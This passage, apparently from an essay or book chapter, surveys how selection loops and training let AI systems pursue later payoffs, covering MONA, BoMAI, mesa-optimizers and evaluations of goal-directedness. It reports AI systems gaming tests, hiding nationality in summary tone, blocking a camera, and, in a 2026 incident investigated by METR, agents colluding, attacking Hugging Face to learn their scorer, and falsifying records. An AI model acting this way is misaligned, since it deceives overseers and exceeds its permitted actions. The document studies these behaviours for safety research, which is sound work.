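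Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward at each step.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. But a myopic agent, which considers only its immediate reward, should defect. Defection is the desired result here because it shows that the agent isn't pursuing later rewards.

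Each agent was a single number that set its probability of defecting. A standard learning algorithm adjusted this number using only the immediate reward. After a fixed interval of learning steps, an outer loop of population-based training replaced the worst 20% of agents with copies of the best 20%. It ranked agents by their reward on the last step of the interval.

Agents almost always learned to defect without the outer loop, but adding it often led agents in large populations to cooperate, even though the rewards and the myopic learning rule stayed the same. Cooperation was more common in larger populations because they were more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent for the loop to copy.

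Shorter intervals between selections also led to more cooperation, which counts against selecting more often as a solution. The myopic learner keeps pushing agents towards defection, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more opportunities to counteract it. Some cooperation appeared even when the loop selected after every step.

Krueger and colleagues explain this case with five agents that all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so the loop replaces a second agent with a copy of it. On the next step, the first defector gets −0.5, but the copy gets 0.5 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated. If we extend the example by one step, both defectors get −0.5 and the three cooperators get 0, so the loop begins to replace defectors with copies of cooperators. The score covers only one step, but it depends on what the agent did earlier. An agent that cooperates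 now has probably cooperated before, so cooperation correlates with high scores.

Two further experiments separated the possible causes. In the first, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximized total reward over the interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step, which suggests that a longer scoring period can be enough to produce cooperation. In the second, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which here kept an average of past rewards for each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. The agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that tends to repeat its last action gets many of its rewards from cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, which makes cooperation appear more rewarding than it is within a single step. However, the agent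 learned to cooperate only when the researchers gave it an early record of low reward for defecting and started it in the cooperative state.

The same overall pattern appeared in a prediction task. A learner had to guess two numbers, each 0 on average. A deliberately wrong guess for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary learners guessed close to 0, while learners in the outer loop often made the wrong guess.

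### Moving the learners around

The proposed remedy is context swapping. Several agents learn in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and at every step they all move to the next copy. An agent that cooperates therefore takes the loss, while the next agent to arrive in that copy gets the benefit. This resembles the shared-index case, in which the plain program always wins.

Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

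It didn't work in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. Twenty recommenders served ten types of user. Users' interests shifted towards the articles they saw, and users returned more often if they liked those articles. The outer loop selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps. Accuracy improved faster than without the loop, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same accuracy, recommenders in the loop changed users more than those outside it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

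Context swapping had little effect on these shifts. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because each copy of the environment develops a different audience, so a recommender that fits one may not fit the next. If they are right, context swapping needs environments that stay similar, and a candidate that has a large effect on its environment makes them less similar.

The researchers built the opportunity for investment into each of these toy experiments, so the results don't show how often real loops favour investment. But they are good evidence that a designer can't conclude that a system ignores later payoffs just because its learning rule does.

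### Which episode counts?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between intuitive and incentivized episodes helps to explain these results. An intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the designers reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation. An incentivized episode is the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. The two can differ, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where a single move looks like an episode but population-based training rewarded agents for what they had done on earlier moves.

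In another of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the designers keep the agent that does best in the final game. The scored episode is one game, but if an agent could do better in that game by sacrificing earlier ones, selection would favour doing so. The incentivized episode could therefore span all 100 games.

In a selection loop, the incentivized episode covers the period in which a consequence can still affect which candidates the loop copies. If the whole process runs from January to July, that period is at most six months, because consequences that arrive after the final selection can't affect it.

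Carlsmith deliberately excludes from the incentivized episode any consequences that an evaluator only predicts. A manager who rewards plans today for their likely profit in ten years can train a system to plan ten years ahead, even though the incentivized episode lasts one day. A loop that scores business plans by predicted profit can do the same, so a shorter episode wouldn't stop the loop from favouring plans that acquire capital.

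A short incentivized episode also doesn't guarantee short-term goals. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible over all time may collect as many in those ten minutes as a model that cares only about the ten minutes, and the reward then can't distinguish them. *Scheming AIs*, which discusses this problem, separates long-term goals that arise on their own from those that arise because they motivate a model to do well in training. These possibilities matter only if the candidate has goals. For a fixed formula, which has none, the nearest equivalent is a harmful side effect that appears after the test.

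The definition has problems in borderline cases. Carlsmith admits that a long-term goal might earn more reward than a short-term one, for example because it is simpler and leaves more capacity for collecting coins. It would then be natural to say that training pushes the model towards the long-term goal, even though later consequences don't affect the reward. One reader called the concept confused and argued that it makes some outcomes impossible by definition when the most we can say is that they are rare. This seems a fair warning, since designers need to know what their process actually produces, which they can't learn from a definition.

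### How later payoffs get back in

In practice, the incentivized episode can be longer than the designers intended for several reasons:

- Something a candidate changes may survive into later episodes. A program might leave files on a disk that later tests also use, or rent a computer that is still available to it the next day. This is persistent state.
- The loop may copy more than the designers think. Population-based training copies a network's learned parameters, so whatever the network learned in one episode carries over to the next.
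- Logs of past episodes may become training data. If a company trains its next generator on everything its winning programs wrote, text from one episode can affect which candidates appear months later.
- People may keep or retire models according to their long-run results. If a company tests trading programs for a day but renews only those that made money over a year, the relevant episode is a year.

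Designers can close the first gap by running each program in a fresh environment and deleting that environment afterwards. If the loop keeps only the program's code and score, a program that invests in resources during one episode can't carry them into a later one. Retraining and renewal are harder to address, because companies have good reasons to learn from experience and to keep products that work.

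These slower loops may be weak. Carlsmith suggests that outer loops can exert much less pressure than the gradient-based training inside them, and thinks the hazier ones, such as researchers choosing among learning algorithms, are weak enough to ignore. The arithmetic partly supports this. A company that keeps the best of four models each year for five years applies ten bits of selection, as much as a single best-of-1,024 draw. But ten bits could be enough to select for resource acquisition if that trait is already fairly common, since acquiring resources tends to improve long-run profit.

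### An agent in a sealed room

One response to these leaks is to seal them all. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before it opens, and every remaining reward in that episode is 0.

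BoMAI chooses actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed. Gaining power outside therefore can't increase those rewards, even if BoMAI has worked out exactly how to do it.

Cohen and colleagues identify a gap in their own argument. BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and its experience might fit equally well with the theory that its reward is what the operator types and the theory that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. If BoMAI adopted the second theory, it might try to trick the operator into starting some process in the outside world that would later alter the memory.

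BoMAI is designed to deal with this by favouring theories that need less memory to predict what happens within an episode. A theory's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it uses and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a theory that needs ten extra cells starts with a ten-billionth of the weight, other things being equal. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so theories in which outside events affect the current rewards should lose to theories in which they don't.

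Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only safe theories approaches 1. The proof assumes that accurate but unsafe theories need more memory than the truth does. Their evidence for this assumption is modest. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those in larger environments used more memory.

The guarantee also holds only in the long run. The 2021 version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, still offers only informal arguments about BoMAI's behaviour before it becomes safe. These arguments are plausible because BoMAI should learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it learns enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. But nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

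Even a perfect room wouldn't make the output safe to use. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is right. If the operator asks for a business plan and rewards the most impressive one, the winning plan may involve buying every depot in a city, and the operator may then follow it. Cohen and colleagues regard deception as a problem people can fix by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in a later episode to argue against its own proposal. That seems reasonable for mistakes people can survive, but a plan could do its damage the first time someone follows it.

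### Approving steps instead of rewarding results

A more practical design accepts that people want systems to plan ahead. Because ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earlier actions led to a reward, it can teach a system long plans that nobody would approve of. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to reward each step separately. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training maximizes

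immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

In the investing example, the plain program scores 1.0 on the first episode and the investor scores 0.9. If the overseer understood why an index is useful and added 0.15 for building one, the investor would win by 1.05 to 1.0. A program that gave up the same 0.1 to open an unexplained network connection would get no bonus and would lose. The system can learn to invest, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

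Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, an agent has an incentive to influence the current step's reward and approval but not later ones. They illustrate the benefit with an agent trained to make a profit, which discovers it can email ransomware. If ordinary training penalizes the agent whenever a scanner detects the malicious code, the agent may learn to compress the code to avoid detection. Under MONA, compressing the code brings no extra reward, because the step doesn't look useful to the overseer.

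MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it received less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern held across ten runs of each method.

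In the second, the same model first summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. The ordinarily trained agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Changing the nationality changed its decisions, which confirmed that it was using nationality. The MONA agent didn't use nationality, and scored about as well as possible without it.

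The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point to the agent's reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent pushes in one box in 10 steps, it gets 0.90. If it blocks the camera with one box and then pushes in both, taking 30 steps in total, it gets 1.70. Agents trained over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

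The result depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the results when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. Basing approval on actual results had again rewarded the agent for the later payoff. Even a prediction market could cause this problem, since its traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward.

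### What short horizons cost

An agent trained with MONA misses good plans that its overseer can't understand. The paper's example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that made sense at the time would probably not have rewarded it. Because of such drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, but suggest developing it for much more capable ones.

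It also doesn't prevent a single step that is harmful and scores well. Designers therefore have to make steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, which may be difficult with very capable systems. A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean less reward or less risk. In one example from the paper's appendix, an agent that looks one step ahead happens onto a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91. A myopic agent could similarly take the first step of a harmful plan because that step scores well by itself. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than searching for such plans, but they don't claim to rule it out.

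*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the grid experiment and replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones. In small pilot runs, the agent trained with the best calibrated overseer never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under a perfect overseer. An agent that did nothing would also never block the camera, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The low completion rate does suggest that an overseer good enough to make MONA useful will be hard to build.

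MONA also limits only the training it replaces, not later selection among the trained agents. Suppose a company trains 100 loan agents with MONA and keeps the one whose decisions score highest. If one of them happens to let nationality affect its summaries, the company will probably keep that agent, because it is selecting on the results that MONA was meant to keep out of training.

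## Does strong selection turn outputs into agents?

A loop that searches for tile sizes will never return an agent, however many it tries, because a tile size can't search for anything. But a loop that selects among neural networks or long programs might return a candidate that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. The arguments about coherence and power-seeking would then apply directly to that candidate.

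Hubinger and colleagues call such a candidate a mesa-optimizer and the process that selects it the base optimizer. The base optimizer usually compares candidates only by their scores, so a candidate's internal objective can differ from the score. The difference may show only in a new situation, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Stronger selection can't always distinguish between agents with different goals. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, which always lights ten seconds later. An agent whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is light behave identically, so they get the same score however many candidates the loop compares.

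### When does inner search pay?

Training can tune a candidate's responses in advance, or it can produce a candidate that works out its response when it needs one. Hubinger and colleagues compare these options in a simple model that measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training has *P* bits to spend on *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. A candidate that can do *x* bits of search takes *f*(*x*) bits to build, and training divides the rest equally among the situations. Each situation therefore gets

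(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total. The last term isn't divided by *N* because the candidate can use all its search on whatever situation it faces. The table uses made-up values of *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*².

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of inner search | Total bits per situation | Total without inner search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
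| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Inner search barely helps when there are two kinds of situation, but it doubles the total when there are 200. Narrow tasks should therefore produce fewer inner optimizers, which favours Drexler's bounded services.

A preference for short programs also favours search, because a routine that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory makes search easier by letting a candidate continue it over several steps. Tasks that involve predicting people may also favour search, because people pursue goals, and a candidate that can model them may be able to reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself.

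The main objection is that fixed rules often need less computation than search. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would add nothing. Developers also often use far more computing time to train a model than to run it, which makes it efficient to do most of the optimization in advance. And a loop that improves candidates in small steps may never reach a search algorithm if a partly built one is useless.

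Designers could discourage inner search by penalizing running time. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that this could make any inner optimizers that still appear less likely to share the designers' objective. Working out what raises the score takes time, so the penalty favours candidates that pursue a simple proxy instead.

These were predictions about future systems, and the 2019 paper deliberately offered theory instead of examples. AlphaEvolve has since produced many programs that search, but in those cases the researchers had asked for search programs. The model gives good reason to expect inner search when tasks are varied, but not whenever selection is strong.

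### What a capable policy has to contain

John Wentworth uses the term "selection theorems" for results about what kinds of agent a selection process tends to produce in a broad class of environments. The betting results are simple examples, because they show which rule for dividing money takes over a market.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about something closer to agency, a policy that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching a workshop and then picking up a tool, or a choice between several sequences. The policy's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem shows that any such policy encodes a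 model of its environment, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The proof recovers these probabilities from the policy's choices. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. We ask the policy to press it 100 times and let it choose between two goals: having the door open more than 50 times, or at most 50 times. We then repeat this with other numbers in place of 50. If a good policy switches from "more than" to "at most" at around 70, the door probably opens about 70% of the time.

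For a transition with true probability *p*, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *p* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the limit on the estimate's error is about 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even if δ is 0.9, the limit for 10,001 steps is about 0.022. But if *p* is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the limit for 101 steps is about 0.005, nearly five times *p*, so a competent policy can still contain almost no information about the probability of rare events.

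The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result also holds when the agent sees only part of the state. Richens and colleagues make no assumption about how the policy was trained or whether its preferences are coherent.

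They also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about those agents. The researchers still recovered fairly accurate models, and the models improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

A selection loop favours such models only if its evaluator requires this range of abilities. The scheduling formula for Google's data centres doesn't take goals as an input, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy for immediate outcomes need not encode any information about the probabilities. Its choices show at most which action is more likely to work, not how likely each action is to work.

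Containing a model is also a much weaker property than having a goal. In the theorem, the goal comes from outside, and the same policy would pursue a different goal if given one. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the model exists, not that the policy uses it to plan. A huge lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and situation would encode a model in their sense, although it would do no search and have no goal of its own. Still, a policy like this could be dangerous if someone gave it a harmful goal.

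### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Even if a selected candidate has a goal, that goal need not be to get a high score. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes a system's behavior without necessarily becoming its goal.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a can. If the robot later learns that the button produces the reward, he sees no reason for it to start pressing the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with trash, not to seek reward.

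Training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents whose main aim is reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness, though most people don't make spreading their genes their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it. If the only way to get reward is to reach a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

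Turner proposes that an agent that cares about reward would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He doesn't rule out such agents, and he thinks some people partly resemble them. But he limits his argument to a common family of reinforcement-learning methods, and says he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. This gap is important because a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and grading. Further training could strengthen thoughts about the score that were present from the start.

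The argument also provides little reassurance about power-seeking, because an agent can have a reason to seek power even if it doesn't care about reward. Turner expects the robot to avoid pressing the button, partly because pressing it might change the robot's goals and stop it from putting trash away. A colleague he quotes adds that the robot might want to control the button to prevent unwanted changes to its values.

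### When the creator counts as part of the agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If we change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, that probability falls to 0.30, and trying to go left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about the change and switches direction is an agent.

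Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent but the frozen policy generally doesn't.

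Google's scheduling formula is a similar case. If Borg began choosing the machine with the lowest score, the formula would stay the same and give bad results. If the engineers reran AlphaEvolve with a simulator that reflected the change, it would probably find a formula with the signs reversed. This adaptation by the loop and its evaluator supports applying arguments about agents to the loop rather than to the formula, but only to the extent that the loop can run again and affect the outcome.

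The definition can also reveal influence that designers have overlooked. Some researchers proposed rewarding a news recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this model may be learned from past clicks. If people's opinions began to respond differently to recommendations, the model would change, and training would produce a different recommender. Selection can therefore still depend on how people react to recommendations when the evaluator learns from their behavior.

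*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) argues that Kenton and colleagues' method can give different answers about the same system, depending on which variables the researcher includes in the diagram. It also argues for measuring the degree of goal-directedness instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. A measure of degree seems more useful for selection loops, because a candidate might adapt to some changes and not others.

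### Loops that contain agents

Language-model agents are harder to separate from their creators because they can adapt without retraining. If someone tells a coding agent that a program will run on a slower computer, the agent may immediately write different code. Several program-search systems from 2026 use such agents to generate programs.

In *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent that runs the search can also rewrite much of the search procedure. Between rounds, it can change how it picks parent programs, what it remembers and how it instructs the worker agents that write new candidates. The evaluator and the total number of attempts stay fixed. On ten programming-contest tasks, Organon beat every search system it was compared with, and its average score on private tests was 20.5% higher than EvoX's.

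In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, Yu and Yang (2026) also apply selection to the agents' instructions and skills. Their system, EvE, keeps the underlying coding agent fixed but lets it revise its own guidance. Several versions start from the same programs and compete to improve them, and EvE is more likely to reuse versions that do well. Both of EvE's runs on a problem from Yu and Yang's own research reached nearly the same low error. When they froze the best-rated version and used it for a new search, the results were worse, probably because its guidance suited the late stage of the original run. Two runs of each method are too few to show how general this is.

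Both systems use agents, so neither is a pure case of selection among goalless outputs. Organon's main agent plans, remembers earlier results and decides how to use its attempts over the whole run. The power-seeking arguments could apply to it if it has a goal that more resources would help it achieve, even if every program it produces is as goalless as the scheduling formula. In EvE, an agent that discovered a flaw in the evaluator could add it to its guidance, and selection could then spread that guidance to later agents. Unlike a lucky exploit in a single program, that guidance would help agents write new exploits deliberately.

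### Agents that studied their scorer

An incident in July 2026 provides the clearest contrast with accidental exploits. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack deliberately vulnerable software, and meant each agent to work separately. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

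Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together on ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

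AlphaEvolve found functions that exploited numerical integration, but those functions represented nothing about the evaluator. The agents in OpenAI's test explicitly reasoned about their scorer. They also worked hard to defeat a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented. Selection by the scorer can't explain this effort, because the check had no effect on any score. The agents were acting on their own mistaken beliefs about how the scorer worked.

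The incident doesn't show how the agents acquired this aim. It took place during an evaluation, and METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The aim could have come from the agents' instructions, from training that rewarded high scores, or from both. The incident also doesn't pass Turner's test, because an agent with an impossible task can't choose to complete it without reward. Researchers could apply his test by giving similar agents solvable tasks and seeing whether they still preferred to deceive the scorer.

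### Where is the optimization?

Researchers can get evidence about whether a candidate is itself optimizing by testing it in situations the loop never scored. Suppose a loop selects robots for reaching a charger in a building where one corridor always leads there. If we block the corridor, a robot that follows fixed turns will hit the barrier, while one that searches for the charger may find another route. If we also move the charger, we can see whether the robot was looking for the charger or for its old location. Success in one new situation isn't conclusive, since a general rule can also work there. But if a candidate keeps finding new routes to the same result, it is probably doing some of the optimization itself.

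Changing the evaluator can separate the candidate's aims from the loop's. Suppose the task is to write a fast program, but the designers start scoring programs only by how short they are.

| Candidate | If someone tells it about the new score | If the loop runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Doesn't change | The loop selects shorter formulas |
| Agent that aims to complete the task | Still writes fast programs | The loop may replace it |
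| Agent that aims for a high score | Writes short programs | The loop will tend to keep it |

The designers need to make clear that they still want a fast program. Otherwise an obedient agent might write a short one because it thinks the task has changed. The designers also need to run the test without retraining the agent, since retraining would reintroduce the loop's own optimization.

A candidate's internals are easiest to inspect when it is short. Anyone can see that the scheduling formula contains no objective or search. For neural networks, researchers can train a probe, a small model that tries to use the network's internal activity to read features such as the positions on a game board. They then change that activity and check whether the network acts as if the board had changed. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or partly in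 the probe. Their method avoids this problem because it uses only the policy's choices, but it may miss knowledge that the policy fails to use well. Finding a model of the board also doesn't reveal the network's goal.

An agent's written reasoning can give more direct evidence of its aims, as it did in METR's investigation. But agents made small falsifications in about 7% of the records METR evaluated, so researchers need to compare an agent's account with independent logs. They also need to check whether the agent was told to get a high score, because an agent with that instruction might mention the score without valuing it for its own sake.
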